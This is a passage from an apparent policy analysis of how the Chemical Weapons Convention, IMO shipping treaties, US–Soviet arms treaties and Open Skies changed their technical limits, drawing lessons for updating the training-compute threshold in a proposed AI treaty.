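An outdated schedule does less harm than an outdated training threshold because the treaty does not define chemical weapons by list. Under the general purpose criterion in Article II, the definition covers every toxic chemical unless it is intended for a permitted purpose, such as medicine or industry, and its type and quantity fit that purpose. The schedules list the chemicals that inspectors monitor. OPCW's *Consolidated Text of Adopted Changes to Schedule 1* (2019) repeats the treaty's statement that the schedules "do not constitute a definition of chemical weapons."

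The Salisbury attack was therefore a breach of the treaty two years before the listing took effect. The use of chlorine as a weapon in Syria was also a breach, as Chemistry World points out, although chlorine is not on any schedule. Listing the Novichoks added oversight, because governments now have to declare the facilities that make or keep them and the OPCW inspects those facilities. Laboratories that make less than 100 grams of Schedule 1 chemicals a year for research or medicine are exempt.

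In August 2020, less than 11 weeks after the updated list took effect, someone poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny with a Novichok that was not on it. The agent combined features of two of the new entries. Costanzi and Koblentz had warned in April that a family of this kind was missing. Navalny survived, but died in a Russian prison in 2024. In February 2026 Britain and four other European governments concluded that he had been poisoned there with epibatidine, a naturally occurring toxin, according to Britain's *Statement to the 111th session of the Executive Council of the OPCW*. Epibatidine is also missing from the schedules, but the treaty's broad definition covers it, as the Washington think tank FDD (2026) explains.

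A broad ban is still hard to enforce without a list. Kelle notes that officials who are not chemists struggle to tell whether a chemical is on the schedules, let alone what its owner intends. After the 2020 poisoning, 45 states sent Russia formal questions, and Russia replied with a long set of documents that did not answer them. Those states could have demanded a challenge inspection, but they had not done so when Kelle wrote in 2022.

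### A vote on permitted purposes

The parties can also disagree about which purposes the treaty permits. It allows the use of some toxic chemicals for law enforcement, a term the negotiators left vague as part of a compromise. Some governments worried that others would develop aerosols of chemicals that act on the central nervous system and make people unconscious, and describe them as police equipment. In 2003 the OPCW's scientific advisers thought it unlikely that anyone would find such a chemical with an adequate margin of safety. Five years later they warned that drug research was producing many new compounds of this kind.

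Australia, Switzerland and the United States prepared a decision stating that the aerosol use of chemicals that act on the central nervous system was inconsistent with law enforcement. The parties adopted it by vote in 2021, seven years after Australia had reframed the debate around these chemicals. Voting was becoming normal by then. The same conference adopted its budget by 102 votes to 12, with 18 abstentions, according to The Trench's *OPCW*.

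The decision clarified the ban without changing the treaty text or the schedules. A new schedule entry would not have settled the dispute, which was about how police may use these chemicals. But an interpretation adopted by vote is weaker than an amendment. Under the Vienna Convention, anyone interpreting a treaty must take account of later agreements between the parties about its meaning, and a state that voted against the decision can argue that there was no such agreement.

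In a compute treaty, the same method would let the other parties reject a state's self-serving reading of "training" without that state's consent.

### An equivalent for training runs

A compute treaty could easily copy one part of the general purpose criterion by stating that its thresholds determine only which runs inspectors monitor, not what is forbidden. A developer then couldn't defend a dangerous project by pointing out that it stayed below the threshold, a defense that the wording of the two MIRI-linked drafts might allow.

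The purpose of a training run is much harder to judge than the purpose of a chemical stockpile. The convention's test of type and quantity lets inspectors infer intent from physical evidence. A laboratory may need a few grams of a nerve agent to test an antidote, but not a ton. Inspectors could apply a similar test to specialized AI. If a developer said it was training a weather model, inspectors could check whether the data and the size of the run fit that purpose, and a large collection of computer code would be suspicious. But a company developing a general assistant to sell has a legitimate reason to use almost any data and as much compute as it can buy.

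A ban based on intent would also miss some of the risks from AI. A nerve agent is toxic whatever its maker intends, and a chemist can usually establish this from a small sample. Nobody can reliably predict an AI model's capabilities before training, so an honest company could build a dangerous system by accident.

Scher and colleagues partly avoid this problem by defining forbidden research according to its effect. Their draft restricts research that advances toward superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify, so inspectors would not have to prove what a researcher intended. They would still have to predict what the research would lead to, and American and Chinese experts could disagree about that as easily as about a threshold.

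A ban on models with certain capabilities, whatever their size or purpose, would give the parties grounds to order a developer to delete a dangerous model that had stayed below the compute threshold. But such a ban could be applied only after a model had been trained. A compute treaty would therefore depend on its threshold to prevent dangerous models from being trained, and keeping that threshold current would matter more than keeping the Convention's schedules current.

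## Shipping rules that take effect unless enough states object

A single objection can delay a technical change to the Chemical Weapons Convention, but a change to the main shipping treaties is much harder to block. After a committee adopts the change, it takes effect on a fixed date unless objections come from about a third of the parties, or from parties whose fleets make up half the world's shipping. Governments have updated safety and pollution rules this way for decades. But when they tried to put a price on ships' greenhouse gas emissions in 2025, opponents attacked both the price and this procedure.

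### Why waiting for acceptances failed

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), a UN agency with 176 member states, is responsible for more than 50 shipping treaties and agreements. Under the early ones, an amendment took effect only after a certain share of the parties, usually two-thirds, had formally accepted it.

This rule became harder to meet as a treaty gained members. Suppose a treaty takes effect after 20 states ratify it and later grows to 90 parties. An amendment then needs 60 acceptances, three times as many as the treaty itself did.

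Governments adopted amendments to the 1960 International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea (SOLAS) six times between 1966 and 1973. None received enough acceptances to take effect, according to IMO's *Conventions*. Opposition was probably not the main reason, because governments included all these amendments in a new SOLAS convention in 1974.

IMO's own founding treaty still requires two-thirds of the members to accept an amendment before it takes effect. In November 1991 the members adopted an amendment that formally added the Facilitation Committee, which works on simplifying port paperwork, to the treaty. It took effect in December 2008, according to i-law's *Amendments to the IMO Convention*. The change took 17 years even though its subject probably alarmed few governments. If a compute treaty had the same rule and its training threshold had to fall every year or two, the parties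 could adopt several reductions before the first one took effect.

### How silence counts as consent

The 1974 SOLAS convention uses tacit acceptance for most of its technical rules, which means an amendment takes effect unless enough states object. The International Convention for the Prevention of Pollution from Ships (MARPOL), adopted in 1973, has a similar procedure. IMO circulates a proposed change at least six months before a committee considers it. After the committee adopts it, governments have a fixed period to object.

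| | SOLAS | MARPOL |
|---|---|---|
| Vote needed for adoption | Two-thirds of the parties present and voting | Two-thirds of the parties present and voting |
| Period for objections | Two years, which the committee can shorten to one | At least ten months |
| Objections needed to block | More than one-third of the parties, or parties with at least 50% of world tonnage | At least one-third of the parties, or parties with at least 50% of world tonnage |
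| Entry into force | Six months after the period ends | Six months after the period ends |

acts.co.za's *Article 16 amendments* reproduces MARPOL's rule on objections. Objecting in time also lets a party opt out. IMO reports that amendments now generally take effect within 18 to 24 months.

The tonnage test gives extra weight to countries with large ship registries. Many owners register their ships in Liberia, Panama or the Marshall Islands, so a few governments could together block a change. The United States has a small merchant fleet and would need many allies to block one. A test based on computing power would favor the United States.

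Opting out is also less useful in shipping than it would be under a compute treaty. Ships have to visit foreign ports, where inspectors can detain unsafe ships. A data center stays in the country that opted out, so foreign inspectors have no similar chance to act.

### A sulfur limit for the Atlantic

A new emission control area in the North-East Atlantic is an example of a technical change made through this procedure. It covers waters up to 200 nautical miles from Greenland, Iceland, the Faroe Islands, Ireland, the mainland United Kingdom, France, Spain and Portugal. Ships there will have to use fuel with no more than 0.10 percent sulfur, according to inforMARE's *The vote on the IMO's Net-Zero Framework is postponed again* (2026). The area also has limits on nitrogen oxides and soot-like particles.

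| Step | Date | Time since previous step |
|---|---|---|
| IMO's environment committee approves a draft | April 2025 | – |
| IMO circulates the text for adoption at the next regular session | October 24, 2025 | 6 months |
| Committee adopts it | Session of April 27 to May 1, 2026 | 6 months |
| Period for objections ends | March 1, 2027 | 10 months |
| Amendment takes effect | September 1, 2027 | 6 months |
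| Ships must meet the sulfur limit | September 2028 | 12 months |

The later dates will stand unless enough parties object before March 2027. Russia has already complained that the area does not meet the treaty's criteria and reserved its position, according to IMO's *Report of the Marine Environment Protection Committee on Its Eighty-Fourth Session* (2026). Russia could have blocked such a change alone in the Wassenaar Arrangement, but under MARPOL it would need a third of the parties, or parties with half the world's tonnage, to object.

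The committee still tried to satisfy objectors. The same package gives governments access to data on individual ships' fuel use. Russia wanted each ship's home country to have a say over sharing its data, so the committee added a clause that lets any government require its express approval first. The United States then complained that this text had appeared too late for proper review and reserved its position on it.

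Even when nobody blocks a MARPOL amendment, the fixed waiting periods add up to 22 months: six before adoption, ten for objections and six before the change takes effect. If the compute needed for a capability fell by a factor of three each year, it would fall by a factor of about 7.5 over those 22 months. An undisputed change under the Chemical Weapons Convention takes about a year. Shipowners need time to arrange new fuel and equipment, but a developer can cancel a planned training run much faster. A compute treaty could therefore use tacit acceptance with much shorter periods.

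### A price on ship emissions

In April 2025 the environment committee approved a far more ambitious change to MARPOL, the Net-Zero Framework. It would limit the greenhouse gases a ship emits per unit of energy, counting emissions from producing the fuel as well as using it. The limits would tighten each year and apply to oceangoing ships of more than 5,000 gross tons, which produce over 85 percent of shipping emissions.

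The draft set two targets for each year from 2028 to 2035. A ship that missed the easier one would have to pay $380 for each tonne of carbon dioxide above it (Ship & Bunker, *Net-Zero Framework Faces Risk of Being Watered Down*, 2026). A new fund would use the revenue to reward cleaner ships and to help developing countries.

Of the 103 states that took part in the April vote, 63 supported the draft. The original plan relied on tacit acceptance. The committee would adopt the draft in October 2025, and the rules would take effect on March 1, 2027, according to Lloyd's Register's *Summary Report IMO Marine Environment Protection Committee (MEPC 83)* (2025).

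The United States worked to prevent adoption. It threatened other countries with tariffs and port taxes before the October session, according to The Maritime Executive's *IMO Fails to Adopt and Adjourns for One Year the Net-Zero Framework* (2025). The Straits Times' *Moment of truth for maritime industry at London meet* reported that Trump also threatened sanctions on countries that voted in favor. DieselNet (2025) reported that he called the measure a global carbon tax on social media and wrote that the United States would "not adhere to it in any way, shape, or form." American officials lobbied governments and individual delegates, according to *A year's delay for shipping's decarbonisation* by Seas At Risk, an environmental campaign group.

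On the last day, Brazil asked for a vote on adoption. Saudi Arabia then moved to adjourn the session for a year, and IMO's lawyers ruled that this motion had to be voted on first. The adjournment passed by 57 votes to 49. China and India, which had supported the framework in April, voted for the delay. Greece, Cyprus, Japan and South Korea abstained, according to CIMAC's *Extraordinary IMO MEPC meeting fails to adopt Net Zero Framework*.

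Adjournment needed only a simple majority, while adoption needed two-thirds of the parties voting. If the same 106 states had voted on the framework itself, supporters would have needed 71 votes. Adjourning also let undecided governments avoid both approving a measure that Washington opposed and rejecting one they had recently supported. Tacit acceptance did not apply yet, because silence counts as consent only after adoption.

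Even if the framework had been adopted, objections might still have blocked it. Liberia, which has one of the world's largest ship registries, opposed it. Greece, Cyprus and Malta also have large fleets, and all three had threatened to break with the European Union's common position. States with half the world's tonnage might therefore have objected during the objection period.

The dispute also delayed work that had little to do with carbon pricing. The Atlantic emission control area was part of the same package in October, according to Bureau Veritas, a company that inspects and certifies ships. The committee adopted it separately six months later.

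### The dispute over silence

During the October session, some governments proposed that the framework take effect only by explicit acceptance, which would require two-thirds of the parties, with at least half the world's tonnage, to notify IMO that they accepted it. MARPOL already lets the committee choose this route when it adopts an amendment to an annex. The drafting group prepared both versions, but the session ended before delegates could choose, according to LISCR's *MEPC ES 2 meeting summary*.

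Suppose 40 of 99 parties accept the framework, 20 object and 39 do nothing. Under tacit acceptance, it takes effect if the objectors have less than half the tonnage, because blocking it by number would take 33 objections. Under explicit acceptance, it fails because it needs 66 acceptances. A determined third of the parties can block the framework under either procedure, so the choice matters most when many governments stay silent.

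The United States repeated the demand in 2026, arguing that any agreement on shipping emissions was too significant for tacit acceptance. The United Arab Emirates objected to using MARPOL for the fund. It called MARPOL's air pollution annex a technical instrument and wanted a separate agreement. According to BIMCO (2025), a shipping industry association, IMO's legal division had advised that the parties could put an economic measure into MARPOL.

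The opponents reasonably argued that governments which agreed in advance to routine changes in fuel standards had not necessarily agreed to an international fund that might collect vast sums. Explicit acceptance would give legislatures more opportunity to consider the charge before it became binding.

But explicit acceptance would also have made American pressure more effective. A government that feared tariffs could let the framework take effect under tacit acceptance by doing nothing after the vote, but under explicit acceptance it would have to send IMO a formal notice of support. Governments had been slow to accept even uncontroversial amendments, so the framework could have taken many years to take effect.

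### No vote in 2026

On March 16, 2026, the United States asked IMO to stop considering the framework, according to National Law Review's *IMO Net-Zero Framework* (2026). At the committee's spring session, researchers at University College London counted 59 countries in favor of keeping it as the basis for further work and 51 in favor of reopening it, according to Ship & Bunker's *MEPC 84*. Countries in favor of keeping it made up only 54 percent of those taking a position.

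An alternative led by Argentina attracted support from 24 countries. It would have tied the emissions limits to the actual use of low-carbon fuels and considered whether those fuels were affordable and available. This would avoid forcing shipowners to buy fuel that nobody can supply, but it would also weaken their incentive to create a market for it. In a compute treaty, a limit tied to the methods developers already use would have a similar flaw, because it would change only after developers had adopted more efficient methods.

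IMO had reserved December 4 to resume the adjourned session if the committee agreed. Talks in late November produced no agreed text, and several delegations argued that mandatory payments did not belong in MARPOL's air pollution annex, according to Ship & Bunker's *No Net-Zero Framework Vote This Week as IMO Extends MEPC 85* (2026). The regular committee used the reserved day instead, so there was no vote on adoption.

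IMO Secretary-General Arsenio Dominguez said that forcing a decision at the expense of unity could complicate later work on guidelines and certification (Gao, 2026, *Global shipping emissions talks face hurdles as industry seeks regulatory certainty*). Governments at the IMO do not always wait for unity. In the spring, the same committee had outvoted Iran 59 to 3 on a resolution about the Strait of Hormuz. But Iran had few allies, while the framework's opponents included dozens of states and the world's largest economy.

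Instead of voting, governments agreed on an outline for a new legal text. Under its provisional schedule, the rules would take effect in 2029 and ships would have to comply from January 1, 2030. The outline replaces the two sets of targets with one set that would split in two later, but it does not specify the targets or when the split would happen. It also includes an option, based on an idea from a group that includes Saudi Arabia and Iraq, for companies to invest in cleaner shipping instead of paying into the fund. Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026) quotes a delegate who said nobody really knew how this would work.

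The search for wider support may still fail. Tonga warned that the outline only postponed the main disputes, and Tuvalu threatened to go to international courts. Governments would have to approve the new text in April 2027 before they could adopt it in October, according to Arab News' *UN maritime agency delays adopting plan to decarbonize ships*. Even on this schedule, the rules would take effect about two years later than planned.

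Meanwhile, the December session settled new technical rules for certifying ship engines, including those that burn ammonia, that take effect in July 2028, and stricter checks on ballast water treatment that start in May 2029, according to newmoney's *Ο Διεθνής Ναυτιλιακός Οργανισμός (ΙΜΟ) βάζει στο τραπέζι νέο πλαίσιο* (2026). This is strong evidence that the same institution can change some rules quickly while it remains deadlocked over others. It does not show how much of the deadlock was due to cost, because the framework also created a new fund and faced unusually strong American pressure.

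A training threshold is a number, like the sulfur limit, but governments would probably treat a change to it more like the carbon price, because it could affect their security and their largest companies. If a compute treaty let the parties choose between tacit and explicit acceptance for each amendment, those opposed to a lower threshold would ask for explicit acceptance. The drafters could prevent this by requiring tacit acceptance for every change to the threshold. Governments would then argue about the procedure before signing, and some might refuse to join.

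## American and Soviet arms treaties, Open Skies and their joint commissions

A single state can rarely block a technical change to a shipping treaty, but either party to a two-state treaty always can. The United States and the Soviet Union, and later Russia, limited their nuclear arms through two-state treaties from 1972 and set up joint commissions to settle technical questions. They were in a similar position to the two governments on the council that Scher and colleagues propose for AI. The commissions agreed on definitions and inspection procedures, but governments that wanted a large change to the limits usually failed to get it. A government that wanted looser limits could leave the treaty.

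### The ABM Treaty and its commission

An anti-ballistic missile (ABM) system detects incoming nuclear missiles and tries to shoot them down. The Congressional Research Service's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty Demarcation and Succession Agreements* explains that many officials in the early 1970s believed that if one side built large defenses, the other would build more missiles to overwhelm them. The *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems* (1972) therefore allowed each side to defend only two areas, its capital and one field of missile silos, with no more than 100 interceptor missiles in each. Article V banned developing, testing or deploying ABM systems at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile launchers on land.

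Both governments had to agree to an amendment and then ratify it. They used this procedure in July 1974 to cut each side's permitted areas from two to one, and each gave up an area it had not built on. The Soviet Union kept its system around Moscow, and the United States kept one at a missile field but later dismantled it as poor value for money, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Split at Talks Reflects Dispute Over Meaning of 1972 ABM Pact* (1986).

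Smaller questions went to the Standing Consultative Commission, which the two governments formally established in December 1972, according to the CIA's *Standing Consultative Commission (SCC)*. Its members could discuss suspected violations, changes in the strategic situation and proposals for amendments, but they could settle a question only if both governments agreed.

One of their tasks was to define the phrase "tested in an ABM mode." The treaty did not limit defenses against aircraft, so either side could have built an ABM system and called it an air defense. Article VI therefore forbade testing other missiles and radars in an ABM mode, but no article defined the term. The Standing Consultative Commission's *Agreed Statement Regarding Certain Provisions of Articles II, IV, and VI* defined it in November 1978, six years after the treaty took effect. An interceptor met the definition if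 an ABM radar had guided it in an attempt to hit a strategic missile, even if it missed. If engineers later built interceptors that needed no such radar, the two sides would discuss the definition again.

The two governments did this without amending the treaty. In June 1985 they added the *Common Understanding Related to Paragraph 2 of Section III* (1985), which took effect when they signed it. They agreed not to launch strategic missiles or interceptors at a test range while the air defenses there were operating, except when a hostile or unidentified aircraft suddenly appeared.

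### Systems based on "other physical principles"

Four months later, the two governments were in a much larger dispute about new technology. The negotiators of 1972 had thought lasers or other devices might one day replace interceptor missiles, and they addressed this in one of the treaty's *Agreed Statements, Common Understandings, and Unilateral Statements* (1972). Under Agreed Statement D, if someone created ABM systems "based on other physical principles," the two sides would discuss specific limits on those systems in the commission and then adopt the limits as an amendment. Until they did, neither side could deploy such systems.

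President Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a research program that included space-based defenses, raised the question of whether the treaty allowed either side to test them. Under the traditional reading, Article V banned tests of any space-based ABM system, whatever its technology. Article II supported this reading because it defined an ABM system by its purpose and listed missiles, launchers and radars only as its current parts. In 1985 lawyers at the Pentagon and the State Department concluded that the articles covered only the technology of 1972. Newer technology would then fall under Statement D, which restricted only deployment.

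Robert McFarlane, the national security adviser, announced the broader reading of the ABM Treaty on television on October 6, 1985. Paul Nitze, Reagan's special adviser on arms control, called the legal question ambiguous in a memorandum to McFarlane the next day, *ABM Treaty Interpretation*. He noted that both governments accepted that "creating" a system could include testing it. The negotiating record also showed that the Soviets had resisted the strict controls on future systems that the Americans wanted.

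But Nitze warned that a literal reading could damage the American case against a large Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk. Agreed Statement F limited such radars to a "potential" of three million, calculated as average power in watts times antenna area in square meters, but it exempted radars for tracking objects in space. Read literally, the exemption favored the Soviet Union.

The Soviets said that carrying out the program would violate the treaty. Many European allies opposed the broader reading too, and Gerard Smith, who had led the American negotiators in 1972, said it would gut the treaty. Within a week Reagan compromised. In his directive *The ABM Treaty and the SDI Program* (1985), he called the broader reading "fully justified" but kept the program within the traditional one.

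Reagan acknowledged that this restraint slowed the research, raised its cost and left more technical uncertainty. Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger later complained that engineers had redesigned one planned interception "to miss," according to the Office of the Historian's *Minutes of a National Security Planning Group Meeting*. In 1993 the Clinton administration endorsed the traditional reading, as Malamud (1993) reported in *U.S. to Adhere to "Narrow" ABM Interpretation*.

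The commission did not resolve this dispute. Nitze's main argument for restraint was that the program needed the support of Congress and the allies. Soviet objections alone might not have been enough. Drafters of a compute treaty could copy Statement D by forbidding large training runs on unforeseen kinds of hardware until the parties agreed on how to count them. They would also need to specify how much testing developers could do in the meantime.

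At the Reykjavik summit in October 1986, the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev tried to settle the matter with an amendment to confine SDI to the laboratory for ten years. Reagan refused. As the Los Angeles Times pointed out, Gorbachev's proposal implied that the existing treaty would not stop the program. A government that asks for a clearer rule risks having its rival cite the request as evidence that the old rule did not apply.

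### A dividing line in speed and range

During the Gulf War of 1991, Iraq fired dozens of short-range missiles at Israel and at allied forces in Saudi Arabia. The attacks increased American interest in defenses against theater missiles, which are weapons for regional wars. The ABM Treaty did not limit such defenses, but it forbade giving them the ability to stop strategic missiles. It set no numerical threshold to distinguish theater missiles from strategic ones.

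The 1972 understanding of "strategic" had also become outdated. It included a Soviet submarine missile with a range of only 1,400 kilometers. By the 1990s the two sides had retired their older, short-range submarine missiles, while China had a theater missile with a range of 3,500 kilometers. If 1,400 kilometers was still the dividing line, a defense against the Chinese missile would fall under the treaty.

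The Clinton administration opened talks in November 1993. It proposed that the treaty cover only interceptors with a demonstrated ability to destroy targets flying faster than 5 kilometers per second. The Chinese missile reached about 5, and modern strategic missiles at least 7, so the proposed limit was at the edge of a natural gap in missile speeds. Nobody has found a similar gap in training compute between harmless and dangerous AI models.

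Russia wanted to limit the interceptor's own speed to 3 kilometers per second. It feared that a fast interceptor could stop Russian strategic missiles even if the United States never tested it against one. The American army's THAAD system, at about 2.8 kilometers per second, would have met this limit, but two navy designs, at 4 to 4.8 kilometers per second, would not have.

The compromise consisted of the Standing Consultative Commission's *First Agreed Statement* (1997), which covered slower interceptors, and its *Second Agreed Statement* (1997), which covered faster ones.

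| | Slower interceptors | Faster interceptors |
|---|---|---|
| Interceptor speed | Up to 3 kilometers per second | Above 3 kilometers per second |
| Maximum target speed in tests | 5 kilometers per second | 5 kilometers per second |
| Maximum target range in tests | 3,500 kilometers | 3,500 kilometers |
| Space-based interceptors | Always count as faster | Banned |
| Who judges compliance | Both sides accept systems that meet these conditions | Each country judges its own systems |

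The interceptor speed of 3 kilometers per second was therefore not a ceiling. Both sides promised to consult in the commission as the technology changed. Some Russian observers thought this meant the United States needed Russia's agreement before it deployed a fast system, but the Clinton administration denied this.

*SCC Parties Clear Final Hurdle For ABM-TMD 'Demarcation' Accords* (Cerniello, 1997) reports that the talks took nearly four years. In October 1996 Russia refused at the last minute to sign the first part before the second was ready. Presidents Clinton and Yeltsin had to settle the main points themselves in Helsinki in March 1997, and the governments signed both parts that September.

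### From a failed amendment to withdrawal

The Clinton administration at first described the talks as a clarification of the treaty, which would not need the Senate's consent. Many members of Congress disagreed, partly because they disliked the terms and wanted a vote on them. In 1996 the administration conceded that the first agreement changed the treaty in substance, and the next year it promised to submit both agreements to the Senate.

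The agreements could take effect only alongside a memorandum that named Russia, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan as the Soviet Union's successors under the treaty. Some opponents feared that the other three states would support Russia against later American amendments. The administration replied that these states had their own interests and had not complicated the talks.

It also decided to wait until Russia had ratified START II, a separate treaty on long-range nuclear weapons. Russia's parliament approved START II and the 1997 agreements in the spring of 2000, but it would not let START II take effect until the United States had ratified the 1997 agreements, according to the U.S. *Senate Executive Report 111-6*. The administration never submitted the memorandum to the Senate, according to the Arms Control Association, a Washington research group.

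By then the administration wanted a much larger change. In January 2000 it gave Russia a draft amendment, which the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Draft Protocol to the ABM Treaty and Associated 'Talking Points'* reproduces. The amendment would have let each country build a limited defense of its whole territory, with 100 interceptors in one area of its choice. *Leaked Documents Detail U.S. ABM Strategy* (Boese, 2000) reports the American estimate that this system could destroy at best 20 to 25 warheads accompanied by simple decoys. Under Russia's proposal for the next arms treaty, each side would keep 1,500 to 2,000 warheads.

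Russia still refused, probably in part because the draft let either side demand further talks from March 2001 and the United States already planned to add another 150 interceptors. Because the clause made later revisions easier, Russia had more reason to reject the first concession. A compute treaty could face the same difficulty if one party saw each small increase in the training threshold as a step toward further increases.

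Twenty-five Republican senators opposed the draft for the opposite reason. They thought one site was too few and told Clinton that such an agreement had little hope of Senate approval. Foreign Relations Committee chairman Jesse Helms promised that any modified treaty would be "dead-on-arrival." In June, President Putin told Clinton that Russia still opposed any amendment, according to the Arms Control Association's *Little Progress on ABM, START at Moscow Summit*.

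On December 13, 2001, President George W. Bush gave the six months' notice required to withdraw from the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Withdrawal From the ABM Treaty* includes the diplomatic note, in which the United States cited the spread of ballistic missiles and weapons of mass destruction as the "extraordinary events" that justified leaving. The withdrawal took effect in June 2002, and Russia then announced that it would no longer observe its START II commitments.

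### Technical changes under New START

The *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Russian Federation* (2010), known as New START, took effect on February 5, 2011, according to the U.S. Department of Defense. It limited each side to 700 deployed long-range missiles and bombers, 1,550 warheads on them, and 800 launchers and bombers in total. Each missile counted as one whatever its range or accuracy, so the parties did not have to recalculate the limits as missiles improved. A limit on chip clusters, by contrast, has to account for each chip's speed.

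Article XV of New START gave the parties two ways to change the text. An amendment needed ratification, like the treaty itself. But the two governments could change the protocol, which contained the detailed rules, without legislative approval if they agreed in the Bilateral Consultative Commission and the change did not affect "substantive rights or obligations."

Members of the Bilateral Consultative Commission signed seven agreements between 2012 and 2017. The first, *Agreement Number 1* (2012), covered how to demonstrate equipment for playing back missile test data. Each agreement took effect the day it was signed. Most filled in procedures that the treaty had left open. In 2014, for example, the two sides agreed that American officials would measure the position of a cover on Trident II missiles during inspections, and that the average of two measurements had to be within three centimeters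 of a fixed value.

Only two of the seven rewrote existing text under Article XV. One, in 2015, changed when the commission held its yearly discussion of missile test data. The other, in 2017, updated the list of American radiation detectors. It also required inspectors to remove any detector that could measure radiation other than neutrons, which shows that the two sides were careful not to reveal extra information even in a minor technical change.

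If a compute treaty had the same rule, its commission could replace inspection equipment or change the date of a yearly report. But lowering the training threshold from 10²⁴ to 10²³ FLOP would take away a substantive right and need ratification. Changes to the method of counting FLOP could cause disputes, since a new method might put a previously permitted run above the threshold even if the threshold stayed the same.

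New START also had a clause on unforeseen weapons, Article V, which let a party raise the question in the commission if it believed a new kind of strategic arm was emerging. Unlike Agreed Statement D, the clause did not stop either side from deploying the weapon while the two sides talked. In 2018 Putin presented a nuclear-powered cruise missile and a nuclear-armed underwater drone, neither of which fitted the treaty's categories. The United States could raise them, but Russia had no duty to accept limits on them. A similar clause in a compute treaty would favor whichever side developed a new training method first.

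New START was to last ten years, with an extension of no more than five. The United States and Russia agreed to the full extension in 2021, Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired on February 5, 2026. A fixed term gives both sides a deadline for negotiating a replacement, but if they miss it, the limits and inspections end together. The ABM Treaty had no end date, so its limits stayed in force until one side withdrew.

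### Digital cameras under Open Skies

The Treaty on Open Skies had a larger membership, eventually 34 states including the United States and Russia, which handled a change in hardware by consensus. Members let one another fly unarmed observation aircraft over their whole territory and shared the images. Film and digital cameras may have a resolution no finer than 30 centimeters, and thermal sensors no finer than 50, according to the Berlin research group BITS (2018).

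The limit applies to the detail in the picture, so a better camera does not automatically break it. In its *Decision Number Thirteen to the Treaty on Open Skies* (1994), the Open Skies Consultative Commission set out how to calculate the lowest altitude at which an aircraft may use a particular camera. If one camera reaches a resolution of 30 centimeters from 2,000 meters, a camera twice as sharp reaches it from 4,000 meters, so its aircraft must fly at least that high. Members can test a camera before anyone uses it over foreign territory.

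Replacing film still took years, because members had to agree on how to test digital equipment and then approve each installation. In 2006 their sensor experts drew up new procedures for sharing and reviewing data before certification, and the commission adopted them. By 2007 the experts thought black-and-white film was obviously becoming obsolete, according to a report on the website of the OSCE, a European security organization. But the first digital system, on Russia's An-30B aircraft, did not have all 34 members' approval until June 2014, when the United States certified it, according to TASS's *US certifies Russia's new surveillance equipment for Open Skies flights*.

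A second Russian aircraft, the larger Tu-154, needed its own certification. Russia ran about 300 flight and ground tests over three years and shared the results with all members, according to Defense Mirror's *Russia To Use Digital Video Cameras On Surveillance Flights*. Fifty foreign experts attended a preliminary certification in April 2016. Sputnik's *Russia First to Adopt Digital Cameras on Open Skies Flights* (2016) reported that experts from 22 states confirmed that June that the system met the treaty's requirements.

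Some members of the US Congress strongly opposed the Russian cameras because they expected Russia to gain important intelligence, according to *Success for Russia*, a Russian state media article. The camera manufacturer Teledyne Imaging says the American air force worried that computer processing could bring out details finer than 30 centimeters in a digital image. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an American research group, replies that the switch from film added no new capabilities and that commercial satellites already offered a resolution of 25 centimeters.

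The satellites make it unlikely that Russia gained much, although an aircraft can fly below clouds and choose its route. The 30-centimeter limit had also lost some of its purpose, because anyone could buy a sharper picture while members spent years making sure that new cameras met the limit. In 2016 the United States began its own conversion with a three-year contract worth $36.6 million.

The United States and Russia agreed on new cameras for Open Skies flights but disagreed about where the aircraft could fly. The United States withdrew from the treaty in November 2020, after accusing Russia of restricting flights over Kaliningrad and near Russia's border with Georgia. Russia left in December 2021.

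### Why small changes succeeded

The successful technical changes did not alter the balance of power. Both sides needed working inspection equipment, and replacing a neutron detector made neither side stronger. Officials could also put such changes into force by signing them, so opponents in the Senate or the Russian parliament could not attach conditions.

A limit on interceptor speed is as easy to write down as the position of a missile cover, but the talks about it took nearly four years because the answer affected which weapons the United States could build. A training threshold is more like the speed limit than the cover, since a small change in the number could stop a valuable project.

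The 1974 amendment is an exception to the pattern because it halved the ABM Treaty's main limit. Neither side had built on the area it gave up. This suggests that governments could lower a training threshold most easily before their developers depended on runs just below it. They would have to act early, because better training methods make smaller runs more useful and so harder to give up.

Withdrawal mainly helps a government that wants looser limits. The United States could leave the ABM Treaty and build the defenses that Russia would not allow. A government that wanted a lower training threshold could not get it by leaving, because its rival would then have no threshold. It could threaten to leave, but the threat would work only if the rival valued the treaty more than the freedom to do larger training runs. A rival satisfied with the old threshold could keep it without withdrawing or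 negotiating.

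## How the procedures compare when applied to a compute limit

In nearly all of these cases, the old rule stays in force until enough governments agree to replace it. This works well for a limit whose effect stays the same over time. But a training threshold gets looser every year as training methods improve, so a government that wants larger training runs can simply wait.

| Case | Who proposes a change | Decision rule | Without a decision | Months from proposal to effect | Can a state opt out? | What happened |
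|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI draft with a US–China council | Director-general | Consensus of both countries | Old limit stays | Not fixed | No, it must accept or leave | Only a draft |
| Website AI draft | Director-general | Majority of Council members voting | Old limit stays | Not fixed; vote after 24 hours | No | Only a draft |
| Wassenaar computer limit | Any member | Consensus | Old limit stays | 12 for the new unit of 2006 | Yes, in practice | Limits rose; Russia later blocked new controls |
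| US chip controls | US government | One government decides | Old limit stays | 1 after the 2023 announcement | Not applicable | Loophole closed after a year; later policy reversals |
| EU training threshold | European Commission | Adoption by the Commission, then no objection from Parliament or the Council | Old threshold stays | At least 3 after adoption | No | Apparently never changed |
| Montreal Protocol adjustment | Any party | Consensus, or two-thirds including majorities of developing and developed countries | Existing schedule stays | About 14 for HCFCs | No | Seven rounds, mostly stricter |
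| Chemical weapons lists | Any party | No objection within 90 days, or a two-thirds vote | Old list stays | About 12 if undisputed, 20 for the Novichoks | No | First change after 23 years |
| MARPOL amendment | Any party | Two-thirds vote, then too few objections | Old rule stays until adoption | About 22 | Yes | Sulfur limit adopted, carbon price stalled |
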